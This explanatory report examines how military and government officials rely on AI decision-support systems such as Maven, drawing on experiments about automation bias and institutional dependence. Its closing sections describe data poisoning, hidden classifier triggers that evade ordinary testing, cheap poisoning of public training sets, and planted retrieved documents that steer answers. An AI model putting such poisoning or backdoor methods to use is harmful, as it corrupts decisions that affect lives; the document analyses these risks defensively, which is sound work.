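# Reliance on AI-mediated decisions in military and government, and the cost of a compromised output

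## What an AI-mediated decision is and where governments use one

An AI-mediated decision is one that a person makes or approves using information that an AI system has selected, summarised, ranked or recommended. Examples include an officer approving a strike from a list of targets the system proposed, and a caseworker opening a fraud inquiry because software put a name near the top of a queue. In both cases a person holds the authority, but the software shapes what that person knows when deciding.

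Governments have worked this way in simpler forms for decades. Decision-support systems are software that processes data and offers assessments or options to a human, who formally decides. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces them back to the 1970s, when specialists wrote the rules by hand as branching decision trees. Developers have since moved towards training the software on data. More recently they have added large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to write briefings and answer questions in ordinary prose.

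The output of such a system can be wrong because the software made an ordinary error, because the underlying records are out of date, or because an adversary, insider or supplier tampered with the data or the model. The person who signs off on the decision may see much the same screen in each case. The harm depends partly on how far that person and their institution act on the output without checking it independently.

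### From sensor to signature

Take one invented but unremarkable report: a surveillance drone films a truck entering a walled compound at dusk.

Data collection leaves things out. A drone may film one compound and not the one next to it, from a single angle and in poor light. Nobody later in the process can see what the sensors didn't record. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists patchy sensor coverage and deception among the biases that can significantly affect a decision-support system's output.

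An image-recognition model then filters the footage, marking the frames that contain something it has a label for, such as a truck or a launcher. In the Maven Smart System, the US military's main system of this kind, yellow outlines mark potential targets and blue ones mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (March 2026). An analyst who used to watch all the footage can now watch just the marked frames. An analyst who does this sees neither the frames the model left unmarked nor the cut-off score somebody chose for counting a blur as a truck.

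Next, software links the truck to an intercepted phone call, a satellite picture from last month and a database entry giving the compound's function, and a language model summarizes them in a paragraph. The originals had dates, hedges and perhaps a disagreement between two analysts. The summary may omit these, and a reader who does not open the originals cannot tell whether it has. In the summary, a database entry last updated ten years ago can look the same as one updated this morning.

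The system may then rank the compound against several hundred other candidates. An official working down from the top doesn't see the weights behind the order or, in practice, the candidates near the bottom. The next step is a recommendation. Maven, for example, includes an "AI Asset Tasking Recommender", which proposes a weapons platform and a munition for each target. The official doesn't see the alternatives that it did not propose. Wood and colleagues worry that the way software frames a set of options can discourage people from weighing the variables for themselves.

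The person who approves a strike on a truck receives a file giving its location, a label, a rank and a proposed weapon. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) relays an account by Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, of an army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little visibility into why the machine had flagged each target. This second-hand account of one man's experience illustrates what approval can look like, but it can't be used to estimate how often approval happens this way.

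*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same arrangement more abstractly. It defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, which requires a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. Sensing can fail through distortion, coarse detail or lagging indicators while the rest of the loop works normally. On this account, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. In an AI-mediated decision, an official still decides but relies on software for much of the sensing, so a fault in the sensing can defeat the official's purpose even though humans keep every formal power.

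### Two distinctions that matter later

A decision-support system recommends an action and leaves the decision to a human, whereas an autonomous weapon, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets with no further human decision. Wood and colleagues treat the two separately and argue that criticisms of one type of military AI often do not apply to another. The worry with an autonomous weapon is whether it can be trusted to select targets without human review. With decision support, a human is supposed to catch the mistakes, so much depends on what that person can still see.

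Decision support systems can also be divided into narrow classifiers and language models. A classifier picks a label from a fixed list and attaches a score. It can miss an object or mislabel it, and testers can count these errors using pictures whose contents they already know. CSET warns that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data, so a good test result from one theatre may not carry over to another.

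A language model writes free text, and its failures are harder to count. CSET's list includes confident statements of incorrect information, fabricated justifications and a tendency to make users more willing to accept a bad recommendation. A language model's false sentences have the same grammar and tone as its true ones. If an institution feeds a classifier's output into a language model, the official can receive a fluent paragraph that repeats the classifier's mislabelling of a truck and omits its score.

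### Training data, retrieval and instructions

A language model's output depends on its training data, the material it retrieves and its instructions, and any one of these can go wrong while the others are sound.

Training data are the examples from which developers build a model. For Maven's image recognition, these were millions of labelled pictures, according to Tom's Hardware. During training, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the examples. The finished model consists only of those numbers, and nobody can tell just by reading them which pictures led it to treat a certain shape as a launcher, so a bad batch of examples leaves no obvious sign.

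Retrieval gives a model information that was not in its training data, such as this morning's events. When a user asks a question, software searches a document store or a database, copies the passages that look relevant, and gives them to the model along with the question. This keeps answers current without retraining, but if a record is out of date, its contents are likely to appear in the answer as if they were current.

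Model instructions are text that a supplier or an office writes and that software places before every user's question. They might tell the model to keep answers to one page, or to report only diplomatic cables that mention overflight rights. Users often never see this text, though changing one line can alter every answer. A language model receives both instructions and retrieved documents as text and does not reliably distinguish between them, so it can treat a sentence in a document as an instruction.

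Different people can have access to these parts at different times. Developers choose most of the training data long before anyone in an operations room uses the model. The retrieval store changes whenever a clerk files a report, and an administrator can rewrite the instructions in a minute.

### Maven

Maven began in April 2017 as a Pentagon effort to apply machine learning to drone footage. Google was the original technology partner but withdrew in 2018 after employee protests. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over and built the present platform. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, lists intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps among its feeds. The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons* adds troop records and supply data. Tom's Hardware reported in March 2026 that Palantir's demonstrations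 cited more than 150 sources, and Manson reported more than 179 in May.

James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, told a conference on 22 September 2026 that Maven had grown from about 50,000 users in January to over 100,000, according to Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. In March, however, Tom's Hardware reported just over 20,000 active users, fewer than Mazol's figure for January. Perhaps one figure is for accounts and the other for regular users, or perhaps the lower one was already old when it appeared. Either way, use is clearly growing. The Marine Corps extended access across its commands, including reserves, from 1 October, and the Coast Guard put Maven into its updated force plan in November, according to Harper (2026), in *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*.

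On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo ordering the department to make the Maven Smart System a "program of record", the Pentagon's term for a programme with its own protected line in the multi-year budget, by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) quotes the memo's promise of "stable funding and resourcing" and notes that every combatant command already used the system. On 24 November, Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, still referred to a directive to make the change and did not describe it as finished. Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm to her who currently directs the programme. Some confusion comes from a 2024 Palantir press release, quoted by DefenseScoop (2026), which states that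 Project Maven became a program of record at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency in 2023. That statement refers to the earlier project, while Feinberg's memo concerns the Smart System.

Several language models now run inside Maven or beside it. Manson names Anthropic's Claude, although the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February. *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (Terrill, 2026) reported in June that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, had named xAI's Grok in a court statement. Stanley said that Maven users on the top-secret network account for nearly two billion tokens a day (the units in which models process text), or roughly 1.5 billion words. He made the statement to help the government defeat a lawsuit against a power plant that supplies xAI's data centres, so he had good reason to make Grok sound indispensable.

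The figures for tempo measure different things. Those for strikes come from Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran in 2026.

| What the figure counts | Figure | Date of the claim | Whose claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets Maven could process in a day before language models | around 1,000 | May 2026 | Manson, in GZERO Media |
| Targets it could process in a day with them | 5,000 | May 2026 | Manson, in GZERO Media |
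| Targeting recommendations Maven can generate in an hour | 1,000 | March 2026 | Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, head of the geospatial agency, at a Palantir conference, in Tom's Hardware |
| Targets struck in the first four days of Epic Fury | 2,000 | June 2026 | Stanley's court statement, in Terrill |
| Targets struck in 38 days of Epic Fury | 13,000 | September 2026 | Stanley, in Harper |

Thirteen thousand strikes in 38 days is about 340 a day, far below 5,000. Either the 5,000 is a capacity that nobody uses in full, or most of what Maven processes never leads to a strike. Whitworth's hourly figure would give 24,000 recommendations a day if sustained all day, so it probably describes a peak. The sources also credit different systems for the results. Stanley's court statement presented the first 2,000 targets as a testament to Grok, while officials in Terrill's October article credited Maven.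 The fivefold jump with language models is the most informative number here, but it rests on one reporter's account, and none of these figures measures accuracy.

### Other current uses

US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo for the rest of the military, built its own tools inside Maven during the Iran campaign. One scraped incoming State Department cables and summarised those likely to affect the command, such as cables about restrictions on overflight or basing. Another summarised the previous 24 hours for the commander in about 15 seconds. The command says four to five people used to spend hours on this summary. These claims come from one official's interview with DefenseScoop. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*, which relayed the interview, found no independent check of the time saved. The official also said that about half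 of the 33 early tools remain in use.

Some intelligence products may now have no human author. Whitworth announced in March 2026 that by June Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence, with "no human hands" in the template or its dissemination. He was describing a plan, so his announcement doesn't show that the products went out on schedule. A commander who acts on one would still be making an AI-mediated decision, but without a human analyst between the AI's output and the commander.

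General-purpose assistants reach much further into office work. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial language models, in December 2025. By September 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, it had added models from OpenAI and xAI to Google's Gemini, and the department was moving its policy search tool onto the portal and piloting AI for routine contract language. Civil ministries buy similar assistants, largely for drafting and summarising. A single answer usually matters less there than in targeting, but a summary of a policy file can shape a minister's decision much as a summary of drone footage shapes an officer's.

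### The case for adoption

Advocates start with the volume of data. Modern sensors produce more than analysts can look at, and Wood and colleagues, who are not strong advocates, accept that machine processing is increasingly unavoidable. Stanley's 1.5 billion words a day would take about 100,000 hours to read at 250 words a minute. That count may well include the models' own output and many repeats of the same documents, but reading even a tenth of it would take more than a thousand people working full time.

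Officials most often cite speed as the reason for using AI. "Basically, we need to make better decisions faster with data," Stanley told a cybersecurity summit in September. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further in his AI strategy memo of January 2026, arguing that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". Convenience is another reason. By Stanley's count, Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to Croxton (2026) in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*.

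The best part of the case for using AI is probably that officials will miss less, because there is more material than they can review. An analyst misses whatever is in the footage he never watches, and a planner gains nothing from a cable that nobody opened, so even an imperfect filter can be an improvement. The filter should be compared with the overstretched staff who would otherwise do the work, who also make mistakes.

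The evidence for all this is weaker than the argument. It consists mainly of counts of users and strikes and measures of time saved, and most of it comes from Palantir or from officials who build, fund or run the systems. A summary produced in 15 seconds can still omit the one cable that mattered. Stanley conceded a related weakness in September, while discussing supply rather than targeting: "What we're not good at is understanding the entire data architecture." He meant it as a reason to connect more data, including from parts of the supply chain that the government does not yet hold itself.

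## Reliance: how far people and institutions act on the output

Reliance is how far a person or institution acts on a system's output without settling the question by other means. For example, two officers might receive the same list of proposed targets. One dislikes the software but acts on whatever it shows because he has no other source for the same information. The other praises it in surveys but phones an analyst before acting on any of it. If the list is wrong, the first officer will probably do more damage because he relies on it more.

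Trust is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it by asking people about it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked people whether they agreed with seven statements, such as that AI is sinister or that it is on balance more accurate than humans. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, studied what shapes US service members' trust in AI for strategic decisions. These attitudes may predict what people do with an output, but they don't show what people actually do. Counts of Maven's users and tokens measure only use, meaning how often people work with the system. Dependence is what would stop working without the system. An office can depend heavily on software that few of its staff open, such as a tool that one clerk runs each morning to build everybody's briefing.

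| Notion | What it describes | A way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | An attitude towards the system | Agreement with statements about AI in a survey |
| Use | How often people turn to the system | Log-ins, queries or outputs opened per day |
| Reliance | Acting on an output without settling the question otherwise | How often people change their answer to match the system; the share of outputs they act on without an independent check |
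| Dependence | What fails without the system | The share of normal work the same staff can finish with it switched off |

High reliance on automation can be the right policy. US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the angle more safely than even elite pilots can. The instruction in the flight manual is to try to "remain out of the loop" while watching the launch closely (Kahn 2025, *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*).

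People can rely on a system too much or too little for how good it is. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or despite contrary evidence. It can lead to errors of commission, where someone acts on bad advice, and errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is the better guide. The rate at which people switch to the machine's answer doesn't show whether they are displaying either tendency or using good judgement. To tell the difference, a researcher has to know which outputs were right and count separately how often people followed the right ones and the wrong ones.

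Relying too much on automated systems and relying on them too little have both contributed to deaths. In 2003, faults in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn note that the units' established practice was to use the automated settings by default. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

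### Identifying aircraft in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn ran their experiment on 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Sweden. Participants decided whether a pictured military aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using a few features such as the shape of the wing tips. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to decide and some features were partly or wholly hidden.

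After a participant answered, a teammate offered a recommendation, except in some rounds that had no advice. The researchers randomly varied whether this teammate was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right. The participant could then keep the first answer or change it.

People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. For AI advice, the rate depended on people's background, meaning their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. After statistical adjustment, people with the least background switched 20 per cent of the time, those with a moderate amount 25 per cent, and those with the most 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn read this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate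 their grasp of it. Participants who got every practice aircraft wrong also followed AI advice more often, over 25 per cent of the time, against 18 per cent for those who got them all right.

These differences are consistent but small, and all the factors in the main regression together explain only about 2 per cent of the variation in switching. Switching may also be wise when someone has only seven seconds to look and the tail fin is hidden. Among people who doubted their own ability, the share of switches that turned a wrong answer into a right one rose from around half to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased. Experience with AI therefore seems to affect how well people judge when to rely on it, as well as how much they do.

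In May 2025 Kahn and her co-authors gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. They had invited 529 through a compulsory course and offered a little course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
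| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Answers changed after advice, in the summary tables | 14% | 23% |
| Answers changed after advice, in the text | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong answer when the AI was wrong, after adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

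Kahn and colleagues give two different switching rates for each group without reconciling them. In both sets of rates, the cadets switched a little over half as often as the public. The cadets' trust in AI was slightly higher, so anyone predicting reliance from the survey answers would have wrongly expected them to switch more often.

When the AI was wrong, the case most relevant to a compromised output, cadets switched to the wrong answer about one time in twelve and the public nearly one time in five. Kahn and colleagues think training may explain the gap but say they can't prove it. The public sample answered in 2022, three years before the cadets and before most people had much experience with chatbots. The public also did barely better than chance on the practice aircraft, and people who are guessing have little reason to stick to their answer, but the gap remains after the regression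 adjusts for practice scores.

The aversion figures look less solid. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were far more likely to reject correct advice than to follow incorrect advice, but their percentages seem to cover every easier round with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. Each cadet saw five easier aircraft, and an AI gave the advice in 44 per cent of rounds, which makes about 519 easier rounds with AI advice. The cadets' percentages are based on 516 rounds. For the public, the same calculation gives about 1,580, and the percentages are based on 1,592. If the percentages do cover all these rounds, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, saw the AI agree and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice, and the true rate of aversion would be well below 44 per cent. The automation-bias rates would also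 understate final errors, because someone who started with a wrong answer and kept it when the AI agreed would not count as having followed incorrect advice. Kahn and colleagues say that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer.

The cadets also switched almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 per cent) as when it was described as still in testing (4.6 per cent). The researchers had assigned these labels independently of whether the advice was right, so the labels could not help the cadets judge it. Kahn and colleagues treat the difference as good calibration, and outside the experiment a tested system does deserve more confidence. But past testing could also be a poor guide to a system that was corrupted after it passed.

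### A replica of a targeting system

The third study comes much closer to the decision that worries critics. In *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross rebuilt the interface and functions of a decision-support system that a military uses in targeting. They ran two experiments on a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel, who judged proposed strikes whose intelligence came from either the system or human intelligence officers. The University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, shows that the team treated greater deference to AI as a real possibility.

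In one study, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from an AI system. The preference was strongest where the expected civilian harm was high, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, says that the team found no evidence of automation bias, and complains that legal scholars have repeated the fear of it so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom. He also calls this a single study with clear limitations. His account gives the direction of the effects but not their size, so it can't show whether participants hesitated slightly or refused often.

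*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, concluded that participants trusted a robot's advice too much when telling enemy combatants from civilians in ambiguous images. It made no difference whether the robot was physically present or on a screen. *Israel's Use of AI in Gaza May Be Setting a New Warfare Norm* (Serhan, 2024) relayed Israeli officers' reports that they sometimes deferred to programs suggesting bombing targets. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, worry that cognitive bias, system error and speed can distort oversight.

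The field reports are disputed. According to some early accounts, operators of Lavender, an Israeli system that searches databases of suspected combatants, approved a target in about 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably incorrect. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders had agreed to accept. If they are right, the reliance was the commanders' rather than the operators'.

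### Task, stakes and time

The studies disagree partly because they measure reliance differently. The Israeli team compared approval of AI intelligence with approval of human intelligence, but an officer can prefer the human analyst and still approve far too many of the AI's recommendations. An officer who is warier of a strike that only software has recommended may be behaving sensibly, and nobody can call that wariness a bias without knowing which recommendations were right. The aircraft experiments have right answers, but nobody would die from a participant's mistake.

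The aircraft experiments may understate reliance in the field, because participants looked at the picture and decided before they heard the advice. They had an opinion to defend, and in the easier rounds they had seen enough to check the recommendation. An officer using a targeting system first learns of the target when the system proposes it. He has no earlier opinion to compare with the proposal, and no separate evidence unless he goes back to the raw footage.

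High stakes could either increase or decrease reliance on a system's output. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are the same. Refusing a strike that would kill civilians is therefore easy to defend, which fits the Israeli result. The same tendency would make people more willing to leave alone something the system hadn't flagged. None of the three experiments measured this kind of error of omission, and Kahn and colleagues say theirs could not, because participants without advice had no chance to revise their answer.

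The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure, the most obvious explanation for the difference. Participants in the aircraft experiments had seconds to decide, while Shereshevsky mentions no time limit in his. But the cadets, who had only seconds, were not especially deferential.

All three experiments also tested people at or near their first encounter with a system. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when an aid is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies. After a long run of good answers, people learn that checking is a waste of effort. The artillery targeter in Manson's account, relayed by GZERO Media, was sceptical before he began clicking "accept", and an experiment at that earlier stage might have recorded him as averse. The published experiments could not have detected such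 a change, however common it is.

People probably rely on AI to different degrees in different situations. They resist it when the action is grave, refusal is easy and the system is new to them. They are more likely to defer to it when the output is routine, the system has a good record and checking takes work. Most AI-mediated decisions in an office, and many in an operations room, are routine. An experiment that followed working officers for months and planted known errors in the output would settle the question, but no one has run one yet.

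### What explanations do to a wrong output

The Israeli team's abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), presents the "explainable AI" features as a success because they reduced aversion and promoted "more thoughtful evaluations". A commenter on the post, citing figures from the article, says the added explanation consisted of three points of source data. Such explanations help when the system is sound, because officers who know why the software flagged a building are less likely to dismiss a correct warning.

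Lower aversion could be harmful if the system is unsound. An explanation helps to the extent that it raises acceptance of right outputs more than acceptance of wrong ones. Suppose officers accept 60 per cent of right recommendations and 20 per cent of wrong ones. An explanation that moves these figures to 80 and 10 has improved their judgement, while one that moves them to 80 and 40 has mostly made them more willing to accept any recommendation. Overall acceptance could rise in both cases, and measured aversion would then fall. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's account reports separate figures for right and wrong recommendations, so the result is compatible with either.

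Whether an explanation helps people catch a wrong output probably depends on what it contains. In the case of the truck filmed entering a walled compound, the software may justify its recommendation by listing the image label, an intercepted call and a database entry that calls the compound a depot. If the entry is ten years out of date, the justification repeats the mistake and makes the recommendation look better supported. If the explanation also gives the date of the entry and a link to the original footage, an officer with a few minutes to spare can catch the mistake. Similarly, a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that automation bias fell most with designs that pushed people to verify an output independently, while explanations that were simplistic or hard to follow could increase misplaced trust.

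### Reliance built into an institution

Experiments on individuals do not measure how institutions change when they adopt a decision-support system. Every participant in the aircraft task could ignore the adviser and still do the job. But an organisation rearranges staff, equipment and training around the system, which may eventually become impractical to ignore.

Staffing is the clearest sign of this reliance. Kahn and colleagues cite a case study by Emelia Probasco of CSET on the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, in which 20 people using Maven performed comparably to the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which needed more than 2,000 support staff. Sensors, communications and weapons all improved in the roughly two decades between the two, so Maven doesn't account for the whole difference. The comparison also doesn't show that 1,980 people lost their posts, but it does give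 a rough idea of dependence. If the work without Maven still took anything like 2,000 people, then 20 people who lost the system could do about one per cent of it.

With fewer staff, each proposed target gets less review time. If a cell of 20 had to review 5,000 proposed targets a day, the capacity Manson reports for Maven with language models, each person would have 250 to review. A ten-hour shift with no breaks would allow 2 minutes and 24 seconds for each. No cell is known to work at that rate, and many proposals will never come near a strike. But an organisation that chose such a ratio would limit how much its officers could check, however much they trusted or distrusted the software. Manson says the ability to verify or cross-check is already eroding as the process speeds up.

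Shereshevsky considers this expansion a deeper risk than automation bias, though he notes that his argument here is theoretical. In his example, a human-led process might find 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system might find 50 in a day, about 180 times the rate. Armed forces have usually not attacked every lawful target, partly because they couldn't find or process them all. Once they can, commanders may start to plan around the higher number, and a return to the older pace would look like failure. He leaves open whether states in a bitter urban war would show more restraint without such systems.

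Maven replaced as many as ten older systems, Croxton reported, which further narrows the alternatives to relying on its output. The older systems could sometimes produce conflicting results, which gave users a reason to look again. How much of this check was lost depends on where the systems got their data. If all ten read the same database, they would all have repeated its errors, and retiring nine of them would not have made those errors harder to catch.

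The loss of skill is harder to document. An article from the Australian Army Research Centre discusses what the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls "moral deskilling", the worry that soldiers who leave ethical judgements to software will get worse at making them. It also describes pessimists' fear that people take less care when they can blame a machine for what goes wrong. Technical skills could decline in the same way. An analyst who reviews only frames that software has marked gets little practice at finding an unmarked launcher, and a recruit who has never worked without the marks has no old skill to fall back on. This is plausible, and there is a partial parallel in aviation, where pilots now mostly supervise systems they once operated by hand. But nobody in these sources has measured skill before and after an armed force adopted decision support, so the loss of skill is still a prediction.

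Kahn and colleagues point out that institutions can also create overreliance through standing procedures that instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. They attribute the result to senior decisions rather than operator bias. An operator may privately doubt the algorithm and follow the procedure anyway, so a test of the operator's attitudes would not reveal the problem.

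### Whether sceptical staff are enough

Even if all this is true, a defender of these systems could argue that the people in the decision chain are harder to fool than critics assume. The Israeli personnel were most reluctant when the most civilians would die, which is when reluctance matters most. Cadets rejected wrong advice far more often than they followed it. A strike generally needs several approvals, and one refusal can stop it.

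This protection works when refusing is safe and the person has something to check the output against. An officer who holds back from a strike because the file looks thin may prevent a disaster without knowing what caused the problem. Requiring several approvals, however, adds less protection than it seems to. If two reviewers each let through 8.3 per cent of wrong outputs (the adjusted figure for the cadets) and their mistakes were unrelated, only about 0.7 per cent would get past both. But two officers who read the same summary on the same screen will tend to make the same mistakes, so the true figure would be higher, possibly close to 8.3 per cent.

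General distrust also leads people to reject correct outputs along with wrong ones. Suppose 90 of 100 outputs are right. A sceptic who rejects 30 at random will, on average, reject 27 right ones and 3 wrong ones, and still act on 7 wrong ones. To tell them apart, he needs other sources and time to consult them, which an institution gives up when it cuts staff and retires older tools. His superiors see the 27 good recommendations he rejected, so they have good reason to buy an interface that makes him less reluctant or press him to accept more.

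Scepticism protects least against omissions, because an officer can refuse a proposed strike but cannot question footage that a filter never showed him or a cable that a summary left out. Rejecting a system's output can also be dangerous. In air defence, a crew that ignores a correct warning may lose its ship, and a crew that ignores a correct all-clear may shoot down an airliner, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did.

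## Compromised output: ordinary error, neglected data and tampering

The cause of a wrong output determines whether the system's past performance helps predict its next mistake. An ordinary error is a mistake made when nothing upstream of the output is corrupt, such as labeling a bus in a blurred picture as a truck. Neglect means that something upstream has decayed because nobody maintained it, as when a database entry still calls a building a depot years after the army left. Tampering is deliberate corruption. An output is compromised if neglect or tampering made it wrong.

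Testing predicts ordinary error fairly well. If a classifier mislabels 5 per cent of its test pictures, and the pictures it is given in use resemble them, it will mislabel about 5 per cent of those too.

Neglecting the data makes that forecast less reliable, because a test reflects the data only as they stood on the day it was run. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) note in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that models that had successfully predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. Errors like these cluster where the world has changed most. But usually nobody has chosen where they occur, so an office can estimate how common they are by rechecking a random sample of its records.

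Tampering can make the forecast fail completely. Suppose someone has hidden a fault in the same classifier, so that it mislabels 97 per cent of vehicles that carry a certain mark. The testers have no pictures of the mark, so they still measure an error rate of 5 per cent. If the opponent paints the mark on 30 per cent of the vehicles in one battle, the error rate in that battle is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 97, or about 33 per cent. The opponent chooses the day and how many vehicles to paint, and would presumably paint the ones that matter most.

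*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested hidden triggers, planted by poisoning the training data, in small classifiers that sort handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The triggers worked between 96.7 and 100 per cent of the time. Accuracy on normal pictures changed by at most 1.15 percentage points for the digits. For the clothing it fell by at most 3.3 points, in a model with a fifth of its training data poisoned. These are toy tasks, and few attackers could control a fifth of the training data. Still, a tester who looked only at ordinary accuracy would have had little reason to reject most of these models.

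### Hard cases

A stale record is usually a clear case of neglect. But if a compound's occupants left this morning, no reasonable upkeep would have caught the change, and the mistake is better counted as ordinary error. A record is neglected if the institution had the information to correct it, or would have had it after doing the checks that kind of record requires. Those checks should be stricter for a no-strike list than for a phone directory.

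An adversary can also exploit neglect without tampering with anything. If he learns that a record is out of date, he can plan to take advantage of the mistake it will cause. He then chooses when and where the neglect does harm, so a random sample of records no longer predicts the damage.

A supplier's undisclosed change is harder to classify. Suppose a supplier replaces its model with a cheaper version that omits the hedges from intelligence summaries. If the supplier only wanted to save money, this is neglect, because it didn't retest the model or warn the customer. If it wanted the summaries to favour its own products, this is tampering. The summaries could be identical in both cases, and the customer rarely sees the messages and approval logs that would reveal the motive. Either way, the customer's test results are for the old model.

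An output can be compromised even when every item behind it is true. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) mentions an attack on image data that adds only genuine pictures with correct labels. Something similar could happen without any technical skill if an allied intelligence service passed on every sighting of one militia and none of its rival. Software that ranks threats by number of sightings would then put the first militia far ahead, and an analyst who checked the sightings one by one would find nothing wrong. The skewed ranking would be due to tampering if the ally chose the sightings to produce it, or to ordinary error if cloud cover hid the rival.

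Sensor deception is a borderline case too. When a camera films an inflatable missile launcher, it accurately records a fake object, and the model, its instructions and the stored records are unchanged. It makes sense to count this as tampering with incoming data, but it isn't data poisoning, which corrupts the material a model learns from or retrieves. A U.S. Naval Institute article blurs the two by citing, as real cases of poisoning, an incident in which Google's image software mistook turtles for rifles and one in which a Chinese firm got a Tesla to drive into oncoming traffic. In both, people deceived a system that was already trained. The difference affects the repair, since retraining on clean data can remove a planted fault but won't remove a decoy from the camera's view.

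### Points of entry

Corruption can enter an AI-mediated decision in at least six places.

| Point of entry | Who could reach it | Who would get wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | For models trained on web text, anyone who can publish online; for specialised models, labelling contractors and the developer's staff | Potentially every customer of every model trained on the data |
| Retrieved documents | Anyone who can add to the document store or to a website that the system searches | Users whose questions bring up the document |
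| Sensors | The people under observation, using decoys or camouflage | Users of that footage, for that place and time |
| Shared models | The supplier's staff, or an intruder in the supplier's network | Every office that runs the model |
| Model instructions | Administrators at the supplier or the office | Everyone who uses that version of the assistant |
| Human-kept records | Clerks, analysts and contractors | Users of every system that reads the record, and staff who look it up by hand |

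Outsiders can cheaply plant material in public sources of training data, but they can't know which models will be trained on it or how it will affect them. Researchers from Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich calculated that an attacker could poison at least 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia's documents as they appear in training sets, according to *Data Poisoning Primer*, a 2026 report by Shay Hershkovitz for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of attacks, puts the cost of poisoning 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, a public image collection, at about $60.

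Attackers can target a system more precisely through the documents it retrieves. In one experiment reported in the same survey, planting five documents per question produced the attacker's chosen result more than 90 per cent of the time. The public can't write to a classified document store, but an intelligence archive includes intercepted messages and captured papers, so an adversary may be able to get material into it without breaking in.

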